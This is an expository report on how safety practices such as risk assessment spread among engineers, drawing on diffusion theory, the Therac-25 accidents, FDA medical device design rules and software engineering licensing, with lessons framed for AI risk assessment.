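# How risk awareness spreads among engineers: lessons from security, privacy and medical devices for AI risk assessment

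## What it means for a safety practice to spread

Risk awareness among engineers means recognizing that the system they are building could cause harm and that this is relevant to their job. Engineers have tended to develop it late. Makers of medical devices, programmers whose software attackers can break into, and engineers who handle personal data all had to learn to look for harm before release, and people who build artificial intelligence (AI) products are learning it now. Since the 1940s, sociologists have studied how new practices spread, at first mostly among farmers and doctors. Others have studied why organizations copy each other's procedures, and why a procedure can exist on paper without changing the work. Most of the vocabulary for tracing a safety practice from one field to another comes from these researchers.

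The safety practice in this report is risk assessment, which means listing the ways a system can cause harm, estimating how likely and severe each one is, choosing controls, and judging the risk that remains.

### A small risk assessment

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital group uses an AI assistant to draft 50,000 medication instructions a month. An engineer on the project lists what could go wrong, and puts a dangerous dose near the top, for instance from a misplaced decimal point. She tests the assistant and estimates that 1 draft in 10,000 contains such a dose, or 5 a month. The severity is high because an overdose can kill. She then adds a control, an automatic check that compares each dose with the safe range for the drug and the patient's weight. It catches 80% of the dangerous drafts, so 1 a month still gets through.

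Someone has to judge whether one dangerous draft a month is tolerable. That depends on whether a pharmacist reads the drafts afterwards, how often pharmacists miss such errors, and how many dangerous doses doctors wrote when they did the job themselves. The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, more than a third of tests on 10,000 drafts would find no dangerous doses.

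People often use "spreading a safety culture" to mean any of four things, which this example shows can occur separately. Awareness is the engineer's recognition that a drafting tool can overdose a patient and that this is her problem as well as the pharmacist's. Knowledge is her ability to make the estimate and build the check. Practice, or uptake, is the team doing both routinely for every release. Reduced harm is fewer patients receiving a dangerous dose. A team can adopt the practice and still prevent less harm than it expected. If the engineer measured the 80% on tidy test cases, and the check catches only 40% on real wards, 3 dangerous drafts a month get through instead of 1. Harm can also fall without awareness, as when a team buys a drug database that blocks out-of-range doses by default, although nobody on the team ever thought about overdoses.

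*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the best-known textbook on how new practices spread, describes real cases of these gaps. A health worker in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, spent two years urging housewives to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven. One woman in the village boiled a potful every morning with no awareness of germs. She did so because local custom classed raw water as "cold" and therefore unfit for the sick, and she thought of herself as sick.

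The history of scurvy shows that a remedy can be known long before it is widely used. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three, 110 of 278 men had died by the halfway point. The navy physician James Lind ran another trial in 1747, with the same result. The British Navy adopted citrus in 1795, nearly two centuries after Lancaster's voyage, and the merchant marine followed in 1865. According to Rogers, scurvy disappeared from the navy as soon as it adopted citrus, so the remedy had been sound all along. Possible reasons for the delay are that other remedies had their own backers and that Lind was not prominent.

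### Rogers's theory of diffusion

Everett Rogers, an American sociologist, defined diffusion as the process by which an innovation spreads through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation is any idea, practice or object that seems new to the person considering it. The share of people who have adopted it, plotted against time, usually forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off.

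The classic data come from Iowa, where the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked 259 farmers when they had started planting hybrid seed corn. By 1933, five years after the first adoptions, 10% had planted it. By 1936 the share was 40%, and by 1941 all but two farmers had switched. Rogers puts the usual take-off point at 10 to 20% adoption, when enough people have tried an innovation for their neighbours to hear about it first-hand. The Iowa farmers mostly learned of the seed from salesmen, but other farmers persuaded them to plant it. Although the results were spectacular and visible from the road, farmers took about nine years, on average, between first hearing of hybrid corn and deciding to plant it, then another three or four before they used it on all their corn land.

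Rogers explains differences in how fast innovations spread by how people perceive five attributes. Relative advantage is how much better the new practice seems than the old one, whether in money, convenience or prestige. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs; boiled water was a poor fit in a village where only the sick drank it. Complexity is how hard the practice is to understand and use, and it slows adoption. Trialability is how easily people can test it on a small scale, as all the Iowa farmers did with the new corn. Observability is how easily people can see others using the practice and what results they get. In California, solar water heaters cluster, with three or four on one city block and none on many others, because neighbours can see them on the roof. Rogers gives most weight to relative advantage and compatibility.

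Risk assessment does poorly on several of these attributes. It takes time before a release, requires people who take pride in building things to imagine those things failing, and usually produces only a document in a folder. Its best feature is trialability, since a team can try risk assessment on one product without committing to it for all.

Safety practices spread slowly because they are preventive innovations. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) describes these as requiring action now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and the delayed reward slows adoption. For software security tools, the reward "tends to be a non-event", according to *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015). Its survey found that seeing peers use the tools was the strongest predictor of use.

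In the dosing example, a single clinic that produces 500 drafts a month would encounter a dangerous one about every 20 months without the check and about every 100 months with it. Its staff would have to watch for many years before they could tell that the check was preventing harm, but they would notice any false alarms in the first week.

### The Bass model

A marketing scholar, Frank Bass, turned the S-curve into an equation. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought, and tested the idea on sales of eleven consumer durables. Write F for the share of people who have adopted so far. Then

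$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

The factor (1 − F) is the share of people who have not yet adopted, and each of them adopts at the rate p + qF. The term p represents outside pressure, such as advertising or a new regulation, and does not depend on what others do. The term qF represents imitation and grows as more people adopt. At the start F is zero, so all adoption comes from outside pressure. In the middle, most adoption comes from imitation and the curve steepens. Near the end, the curve flattens because few people are left to adopt.

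Starting from F = 0, the solution is

$$F(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-(p+q)t}}{1 + (q/p)\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

and setting F to one half gives the time to half adoption, ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q). With p = 0.01 and q = 0.3 a year, that is ln(32)/0.31, or 11.2 years. These values are illustrative and do not come from data on any safety practice, but they are enough to compare two ways of hurrying things along: tripling the outside pressure, or doubling the imitation.

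| Share who have adopted | p = 0.01, q = 0.3 | p tripled to 0.03 | q doubled to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 years | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 50% | 11.2 years | 7.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 90% | 18.2 years | 14.0 years | 10.3 years |

Outside pressure (p) helps most in the early stages. Tripling it brings adoption to 10% about a year sooner than doubling imitation (q) does, but to 90% more than three and a half years later. With no imitation at all (q = 0, p = 0.01), adoption would take 69 years to reach 50%. If colleagues cannot see each other using a practice, q is presumably small, so anyone who wants the practice to spread has to rely on outside pressure or make it visible.

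*Diffusion of New Products*, a later review of the model, reports that the same pattern has recurred across many products, services and countries. The model is still an awkward fit for safety practices because it assumes that everyone eventually adopts (F approaches 1) and that nobody stops. Real teams drop practices when deadlines are tight or an enthusiastic colleague leaves.

A worse problem is that F counts a team that spends a week on a risk assessment the same as one that fills in the template in ten minutes. Rogers admitted to making this mistake in his own fieldwork. In 1954 an Iowa farmer told him at length about the unusual ways he used a new weed spray, and Rogers recorded him simply as an adopter. Researchers only began to study such changes, which they called re-invention, in the 1970s. A survey that asks companies only whether they assess the risks of their products, yes or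 no, has the same flaw.

### Why organizations copy each other

Farmers decide for themselves what to plant, but most engineers work in organizations where a manager may decide for them whether to adopt a safety practice. Rogers notes that decisions by an authority generally produce the fastest adoption, but that the people who have to carry them out may circumvent them.

The authority's reasons for adopting a practice also matter. In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field grow alike because of three social pressures, rather than because of efficiency, the standard explanation at the time. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) describes these pressures as follows. Coercive pressure comes from the state, or from any other body with power over the organization, such as a customer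 that buys only from suppliers with a certain certificate. Mimetic pressure leads managers who do not know what works to copy a firm that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from ideas about what is proper, which spread mainly through professions because people with the same training bring the same standards to every employer.

All three can affect one organization at once. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the case of WNET, a New York public television station that DiMaggio and Powell observed as it struggled with deep budget cuts. WNET relied on government money and had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Staff moved between broadcasters and took their habits with them, and broadcasters copied their competitors in uncertain times. Consultants recommended a more top-down structure, and WNET came to resemble other stations.

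These pressures are weaker than the theory's fame suggests. *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) pooled 51 studies and found that similarity between organizations had an average correlation of 0.07 with coercive pressure, 0.09 with mimetic pressure and 0.10 with normative pressure. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation. The published version, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009), also calls the influence of social structure weak, but it reports that organizations that conform do better, both in reputation and in substance. The 2007 draft's examples of substantive benefits are lower compliance costs and higher stock market valuations, neither of which measures injuries prevented.

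### Paper compliance

An organization can yield to all three pressures and change very little. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal procedures exist because outsiders expect them. Having a safety department or using an accepted technique makes an organization look responsible and helps it defend against claims of negligence, whether or not the work improves. When an expected procedure interferes with the work, openly refusing it would damage the organization's standing, and following it fully would take time and money. The organization can instead keep the procedure as official policy without following it in daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. When the procedure is a safety requirement, it can be called paper compliance, because the organization produces the required documents without changing its engineering.

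A gap between an organization's formal practices and its actual work need not involve lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, managers leave the details to professionals, keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspection into a ceremony, while people inside and outside the organization assume that everyone is acting in good faith. They expected the gap to be widest where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools, and narrowest where customers can inspect the product. This is discouraging for risk assessment, because hardly anyone can tell from a finished assessment whether its author thought hard about it.

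Changes on paper sometimes lead to changes in practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite the sociologist Edelman's 1992 work on American employment equity laws, in which employers first changed their formal structures and later changed what they did, although they had considerable say in what counted as compliance. New documents are therefore weak evidence either way about whether a safety practice is spreading, because they may be an early stage or the only change that ever happens.

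### Four levers

The four main ways to get engineers to assess risk are training, licensing, liability and tooling. Training teaches engineers to recognize and assess harm, at university or on the job. Licensing laws allow only people approved by a public board to do certain work or use a certain title. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct caused. Tooling is software, templates and default settings that carry out or prompt a safety check during ordinary work.

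Of the four levers, training aims at awareness and knowledge, and leaves practice to the engineer and her manager. Licensing controls who does the work. Liability makes harm expensive and leaves the company to work out how to avoid it. Tooling can change practice directly, sometimes without anyone noticing, like the drug database that blocks an overdose by default. All four can still produce compliance that exists only on paper. Meyer and Rowan listed schooling, licensing, the courts' definitions of negligence and accepted technical methods as sources of ceremonial procedures, and these closely match the four levers.

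The history of American seat belts shows that people can reject a safety default that leaves them almost no choice. A 1966 federal law put belts in every new car, but drivers could ignore them. In 1974, a federal rule required a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it so much that, as Rogers recounts, Congress reversed the rule after a year. Belt use was voluntary again until the late 1980s, when many states began to fine people who did not buckle up.

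## Medical devices since 1985: from radiation accidents to required design checks

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Three of them died from the overdoses. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had carried out a risk assessment two years before the first accident. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits and regulators' files.

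### The Therac-25

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam to a safe concentration. To make X-rays, the machine hit a target with a beam of about 100 times the current, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the X-ray output. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing in its path could weaken it enough to protect the patient.

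The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was out of place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, partly by reusing routines from older machines, and AECL seems to have produced very little documentation.

In March 1983, AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and branches back through the events that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They reasoned that software does not wear out, so the computer would fail only through faulty hardware or random electrical disturbances. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of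 4 in a billion, without justifying either number. AECL had listed hazards and estimated likelihoods, as a risk assessment should, but had excluded errors in the software, on which safety now mostly depended.

| Date | Hospital | AECL's explanation at the time | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | The machine could not have done it | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
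| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | A faulty switch, though tests never reproduced the failure | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Neither machine nor operator could have caused the injury | Survived, after skin grafts |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | An overdose was impossible; perhaps an electrical problem | Paralysed; died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | A software fault, once the hospital had reproduced it | Died after three weeks |
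| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | A different software fault | Died in April |

At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, saw that the prescription called for electrons, and changed the entry to "e". She was practised and finished within eight seconds, while one part of the program was still setting the magnets for the original entry. That part should have stopped when she edited the prescription, but it had cleared the flag that made it check for edits too soon, so it missed hers. Another part read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time.

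The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors and made them read low. The machine often stopped like this, and it had only been a nuisance. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. She pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations put the possible dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment.

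Three weeks later she made the same quick correction with another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through her keystrokes with her until they could produce the fault at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the keystrokes had to be fast.

A counter overflow caused the 1987 overdose at Yakima. While an operator prepared a treatment, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times, adding one to a one-byte counter on each pass. It checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. A byte can't hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, while the turntable was still in the position used to line up the patient with a light. AECL repaired the program by setting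 the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

The Therac-20 contained the Tyler fault too. At the University of Chicago, which trained students on one, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived. The physicist Frank Borger traced the trouble to the students' unorthodox ways of editing. The fault hurt nobody because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off. The comparison is unusually close to a controlled experiment, since two machines had the same bug and only the one without the hardware protection injured people.

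### Why nobody connected the reports

Each hospital dealt with its accident on its own. The physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. In February 1986, AECL wrote to the hospital in Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries. According to the physicist in Tyler, AECL staff said much the same there in March. By then, the Hamilton accident had led to a recall and the Marietta patient had sued. The law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

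AECL's risk assessment made hospitals less alert to the risk of malfunction. After the Hamilton accident, the company modified the switch and announced that the hazard rate had improved at least 100,000-fold, while telling the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. The physicist at Yakima later explained that, because of this claimed improvement, the staff did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned.

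In November 1985, Canadian regulators asked AECL to add an independent sensor to the turntable and to make the machine shut down fully after any dose-rate fault. AECL did not add the sensor, and instead of the full shutdown, it cut the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but hospitals kept using it while the agency and AECL negotiated the repairs. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, not yet installed, would have prevented the 1987 overdose. US and Canadian authorities got AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment only after that overdose. The final repair plan, of July 1987, included the turntable sensor and a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

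### From recalls to a design rule

The federal quality rules for medical devices that took effect in 1978 covered how a factory made a device but not how engineers designed it, so a company could comply with them and still make a device with a dangerous design.

The legal case for change was based on recalls across the industry. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), the agency traced about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989 to design errors, which adequate controls might have prevented. The devices included patient lifts, pacemakers and ventilators. A later study of software-related recalls attributed more than 90% of the software failures to design errors, mostly a failure to validate the software before routine production.

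Congress gave the FDA authority over device design in the Safe Medical Devices Act of November 1990. The agency took almost six years to write the rule, publishing it in October 1996. Its design controls require a maker to plan the project, write down what the device must do, turn that into specifications, hold formal reviews, test the result, control later changes and keep a history file. The FDA workshop slides *Design Controls and Production & Process Controls* explain two similarly named tests, verification as "Did I make the product right" and validation as "Did I make the right product". The rule mentions risk analysis only under validation, which comes late in a project, and the slides used a humorous quiz to persuade companies to begin the analysis at the start.

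The FDA put a legal duty on the company's design process and supplied training to go with it. It did not license engineers or change patients' right to sue under state law, so its approach did not match any of the four levers exactly.

The FDA had to estimate what the rule would achieve, and the estimate shows how little anyone knew about design-related injuries. The FDA's contractor, Eastern Research Group, started with the reports of deaths and serious injuries for 1991 and narrowed them down.

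| Step in the estimate | Deaths | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 1991 | 1,030 | 16,185 |
| Attributed to the device | 164 | 2,211 |
| Attributed to its design (30%) | 49 | 663 |
| Preventable by design controls (73%) | 36 | 484 |
| Preventable, after a correction for under-reporting | 43 | 677 |

The 30% is the share of recalls between 1988 and 1991 that were caused by design. The injury database had no code for design, so the contractor assumed that design caused the same share of deaths and injuries. Using the 44% from the earlier recall study instead would give about 53 to 63 deaths. The 73% came from a panel of engineers and regulatory specialists, who looked at 100 design-related recalls and judged whether design controls could have prevented each one. The correction for under-reporting added 20% to the deaths. That looks low compared with the GAO's finding, even though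 the GAO also counted malfunctions and did so before the law required hospitals to report.

A cruder method, which matched deaths to recalls of the same devices, gave 44 preventable deaths a year. This is why GAO's *Medical Devices Current Good Manufacturing Practice Final Rule and Quality System Regulation* (1996) gives a range of 36 to 44. The FDA expected the rule to cost industry $81.9 million a year, including $57.5 million for design controls, and valued each death avoided at $5 million. At that value, the rule would pay for itself by preventing 17 deaths a year, less than half the lowest forecast.

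### A year without penalties

The design requirements took effect on June 1, 1997, but for the next twelve months the FDA would not punish anyone for breaking them. Companies had asked for more time, and FDA inspectors had little experience judging a design process. The agency planned to train companies and inspectors in April and May 1997.

Until May 31, 1998, inspectors assessed design controls whenever they inspected a manufacturer's quality system. Inspectors normally list violations on Form 483, which can lead to a warning letter and then to enforcement. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) instructed them not to list design findings on that form or use them to support any regulatory action. Inspectors recorded these findings in a separate report, as carefully as they would have on Form 483, and left a copy with the company's managers. The public could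 request the report with any trade secrets removed.

The FDA tried to make the visits unthreatening. Inspectors did not collect documents as evidence of design failings. Under the FDA's *Draft Compliance Program Guidance Manual* (1998), inspectors who accidentally took a product's design records had to return them by certified mail. Inspectors also asked the company to choose which device they would examine. The amnesty covered only companies that took reasonable steps towards compliance, and the FDA could still act against an unsafe device under other parts of the law.

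The FDA planned to review the reports from the first six months, looking for requirements that companies misunderstood and for badly worded questions, and it was prepared to revise the rule. *FDA design control meeting*, a notice in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, announced a public discussion of the results, to be held on February 2, 1998.

The year gave companies trialability, which Rogers thought speeds adoption. A company could show an inspector an unfinished process, get written criticism without penalty, and fix the problems before a known deadline. If penalties had applied from the first day, companies would presumably have learned to hide their weak spots.

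FDA's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 1998* (1998) gives results from the first 313 inspection reports. Inspectors found design control procedures at 73% of the companies but noted a need for improvement in 62% of the reports, so at least 35% of the companies had procedures and still needed improvement. Many companies had not done appropriate risk analysis, and many had not considered human factors, meaning how people would use the device. Over the whole year, more than two-thirds of the inspected companies had potential deviations from the design requirements, according to The Gray Sheet's *Design Control Inspection Statistics Indicate Increasing Industry Compliance*. The actual situation may have been worse, because companies chose which device the inspectors reviewed.

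Enforcement began in June 1998. A year later, *Change Problems Dominate During First Year of Design Control Enforcement*, an article in the trade newsletter The Silver Sheet, reported that deficiencies appeared to be trending downward. Companies may well have been learning, but the inspections were changing too. The number of inspections had dropped by nearly half between 1993 and 1998 as the FDA's budget shrank, and the agency was focusing those that remained on high-risk products. Inspectors also had less to check, which would tend to reduce the number of faults they found. According to the workshop slides, the transition-year strategy had 52 design objectives, while the technique that replaced it had only 15.

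Some manufacturers continued to violate the design rules. MPO (2009), a trade magazine, reported frequent citations of these rules in its review of enforcement against foreign manufacturers. In fiscal year 2019, FDA inspectors issued 300 citations across ten design control requirements, including 48 for missing or inadequate risk analysis. A failure rate cannot be calculated without the number of inspections, but the citations show that some companies were still not doing the central task of risk analysis properly more than twenty years after the rule took effect.

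### Whether fewer people were hurt

The inspection figures measure procedures and paperwork. They do not isolate the rule's effect on recalls or injuries, which is hard to do for several reasons.

The FDA applied the rule to all moderate-risk and high-risk devices at once, so there was no similar group to compare them with. Most of the lowest-risk devices were exempt, but they accounted for only 15 of the 107 design-related recalls in an average year. Europe's device directive became mandatory in June 1998, the same month US enforcement began, and 65% of innovative American device companies exported. If designs improved, either law could have been the reason. Injury reports are a poor guide because the 1990 law made hospitals report for the first time, so reports could increase even while patients were getting safer.

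One could instead track the share of recalls caused by design, since design controls should reduce those recalls and leave the number caused by manufacturing errors roughly unchanged. But the FDA estimated that share at 44% for 1983 to 1989 and 30% for 1988 to 1991, so it had apparently fallen by about a third before the rule existed, unless the two studies classified recalls differently. Any comparison of the years before and after 1997 would first have to account for this earlier difference.

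The best evidence that design checks can save lives therefore still comes from seeing how a safeguard prevents harm, as in the contrast between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. That contrast shows that one particular safeguard works, but not how often a legal duty to consider safeguards leads a company to install one.

### The process that engineers follow

The 1996 rule required companies to do risk analysis but did not specify a method. Most of them use the method in ISO 14971, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2000 and last revised in 2019. The method covers the whole life of a device, and the Therac-25 can illustrate each step.

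1. **Plan.** The maker decides who will do the work and what level of risk it will accept, before it has any results to defend.
2. **Analyse.** Engineers describe the intended use and the misuse they can foresee, then list hazards and the chains of events that could expose someone to them. For the Therac-25, one chain would run from a typing error through a fast correction to an X-ray beam with the turntable set for electrons. They estimate how likely the resulting harm is and how severe.
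3. **Evaluate.** They compare each estimate with the limits in the plan.
4. **Control.** If a risk is too high, they try to design it away. Failing that, they add protection, such as an interlock. Warnings and instructions are the last resort. After the Tyler accidents, AECL began at the bottom of this list, with a letter asking hospitals to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not even mention the hazard.
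5. **Judge what remains.** Engineers confirm that each control works and has not created new hazards. They then decide whether the remaining risk, both for each hazard and for the device as a whole, is acceptable given the medical benefit.
6. **Keep watching.** The maker collects information from production and from hospitals, and reopens the analysis when something unexpected turns up. AECL had three injured patients in three cities by the end of 1985 and no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents.

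The second step is hard to apply to software. A valve fails at some measurable rate, but a programming error produces the same failure every time the right conditions arise, and nobody knows how often those conditions will arise. AECL's 1983 analysts dealt with this by leaving programming errors out. Its later safety analysis, part of the repair programme, included them but gave every kind of software failure the same generic rate. Leveson and Turner compared this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car.

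IEC 62304, a 2006 standard for medical device software, takes a more cautious approach, in which engineers assume that the software will fail and ask how badly someone could be hurt. The possible harm puts the software in class A (no injury), B (minor injury) or C (serious injury or death), and the class determines how much work the programmers must do. All three classes need a development plan and written requirements. Class B adds an architecture and unit tests, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. Hardware that guards against a software failure can lower the class, so companies have a practical reason to keep interlocks.

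The standard also made risk assessment part of programmers' ordinary work. They have to identify which parts of the program could contribute to a hazard, including code taken from elsewhere, and repeat the analysis when they change the code. A programmer on a class C product does this for every release, even if she has never considered that her code could injure a patient.

### What manufacturers did about users

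Companies may see no point in a method that a standard calls for. By 2010, European law required device makers to assess usability formally and document the work in a file. For *The role of the user within the medical device design and development* (2011), Money, Barnett and colleagues interviewed senior staff at 11 manufacturers about how they involved users in designing one of their products. Only one company regularly used formal methods such as focus groups and questionnaires. Most relied on informal conversations with senior doctors, even when nurses, patients or the general public would operate the device.

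One company that made a wound-care product for patients to use at home consulted surgeons, because surgeons would choose the product and persuade patients to use it. Its representative said that appealing to patients without influence "may actually be a waste of resources". Others said that formal studies took too long, that ethics committees could delay them for years, and that everyone they asked had a different opinion. When asked how it knew whether a device was a success, one company answered, "The absence of bad news," which is much the same signal AECL had relied on in 1985.

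The sample is small, consists of companies already working with the researchers, and leans towards devices for surgeons. One suggestive detail about training is that the company that regularly used formal methods had sent six employees on a university course requiring them. The idea for the product under discussion came from that course. However, Money and colleagues did not set out to test the effect of training, and a company willing to send six people on a course may already have been unusual.

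### Which lessons engineers learned

Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017), one of the investigators, reviewed their causes in *The Therac-25* and concluded that engineers had learned rather little. Companies were still replacing hardware protection with software and assuming that code that had been safe in one product would be safe in another. Logs of what a machine was doing, scarce in 1985, had become common, but engineers had more data than they could interpret. Leveson considered the FDA's first response to the Therac-25 impressive but its follow-through weak.

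Leveson argues that most standards concentrate on whether software meets its requirements, whereas nearly all software accidents come from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. A company can therefore pass every test and still ship a dangerous product. The Therac-25 accidents were unusual in that they involved plain coding errors. She also argues that standards leave companies tempted to treat compliance as fulfilling their moral responsibility.

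Leveson goes further and rejects all numerical risk estimates for software. In every software accident that Leveson had investigated or read about, someone had earlier used a probability to convince managers that the accident could not happen. Leveson prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and allows no forecasts of probability. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and over the next 54 years it lost none of the submarines in the programme.

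This is a serious objection to the second step of ISO 14971, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Someone who studies accidents sees the estimates that failed, but not the ones that led a company to fix a problem in time. The submarine record is striking, but a navy that owns its whole fleet can enforce rules more strictly than an agency that visits thousands of private companies every few years. Leveson's criticism of made-up numbers is stronger, and it is consistent with IEC 62304. When nobody can estimate the chance of a software failure, it is safer to assume the failure will happen and design for it.

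### The rule since February 2026

On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced the 1996 rule with the Quality Management System Regulation. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) explains that the new rule adopts the text of ISO 13485, the international standard for quality systems at device companies. The agency considers the standard's requirements substantially similar to the old ones, and design controls continue. The old rule mentioned risk analysis once, while ISO 13485 requires risk management throughout the making of a product and refers readers to ISO 14971 for the method.

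This time the FDA did not give companies a year without penalties. They had two years to prepare for the rule, but the FDA published its new approach to inspections only three days before the rule took effect, according to *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

Inspectors can now also read a company's internal audits, audits of suppliers and management review minutes, all of which the old rule let companies withhold. The FDA argues that this adds no burden because companies already show such records to other regulators. Access to these records could help inspectors check whether engineers follow the documented process, since an internal audit can show that they skip the risk analysis. It could also make auditors more careful about what they write down.

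## Licensing software engineers since 1998

Texas extended engineering licensing to software in 1998, and a law professor and an engineering society have since proposed it for AI. A licensing law applies to the individual engineer, whereas the FDA's design rules apply to the company that makes a device, which may hire anyone to write the software. The public board that grants an engineer's licence can also revoke it, which gives her a reason to refuse dangerous work even when her employer wants it done.

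### How an engineering licence works

In the United States, each state licenses its own engineers. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) describes the standard route to becoming a Professional Engineer (PE). The candidate first earns a four-year degree from an accredited engineering programme and passes an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering. The candidate then works for four years, passes a second exam on principles and practice, and collects recommendations from other PEs. Most states' licences do not name a speciality. Engineers judge for themselves which jobs they are competent to do, and the state licensing board can fine them or revoke their licence if they work outside their competence.

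A licensed engineer approves a final design by putting a personal seal on it, and the seal makes one person answerable for work that many people did. In 1981, walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The lead engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part that a colleague was managing, and later argued that the colleague was responsible for it. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) recounts how a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this defence and held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design answers for all of it.

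Most engineers never need a licence. The law generally requires one only of people who sell engineering services directly to the public, or who sign plans that a state agency must approve, such as those for roads and buildings. Nearly every state exempts federal employees and engineers who work for a company. In 2001, the share of engineers with a licence ranged across branches from 10% in electrical engineering to about 40% in civil engineering.

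*What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999) sets out the conditions of Texas's company exemption. Unlicensed engineers may work only for their full-time employer, and only on its own facilities or the products it makes. They may not use an engineering title outside the company or offer their services to anyone else. If AECL had been a Texas manufacturer, an employee could have written all the Therac-25's software without a licence.

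### Texas and the ACM

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers made software engineering a separate discipline. It had already licensed some software specialists for decades under headings such as electrical engineering. Speed, a former executive director of the board, writes that the aim was to make licensing easier in a growing field where people used the word "engineer" freely and often illegally. Software that runs machinery, electrical devices or power systems counted as engineering, but most financial and business software did not. A consultant who called such business work "software engineering" was breaking the law.

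There was no national exam in software engineering, so the board relied on experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 if the degree was from an accredited engineering programme) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. A bill in the state senate, *S.B. No. 1353* (1999), would have stopped the board from issuing separate software licences until it had carried out an advisory committee's recommendations. The board nevertheless kept the experience route open until 2006.

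Texas had also asked the two main American computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, for help designing an exam. The ACM's governing council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the two societies' joint committee because it thought the committee was working towards a licence. *Not Now, Not Like This*, an article in the ACM's magazine, explains the 1999 vote. An ACM panel had asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, and the board's representatives replied that it was to assure public safety. The panel concluded that no test could do that, because software had nothing like a building code that an engineer could check a design against.

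### Whether there was anything to test

The ACM then asked John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, to lead a task force on safety-critical software. Its members unanimously rejected the PE licence. A licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge, and the IEEE committee drafting one had explicitly left out the special skills that safety-critical systems require. Researchers had also tested few software engineering techniques scientifically, so experts would struggle to agree on what belonged in the exam.

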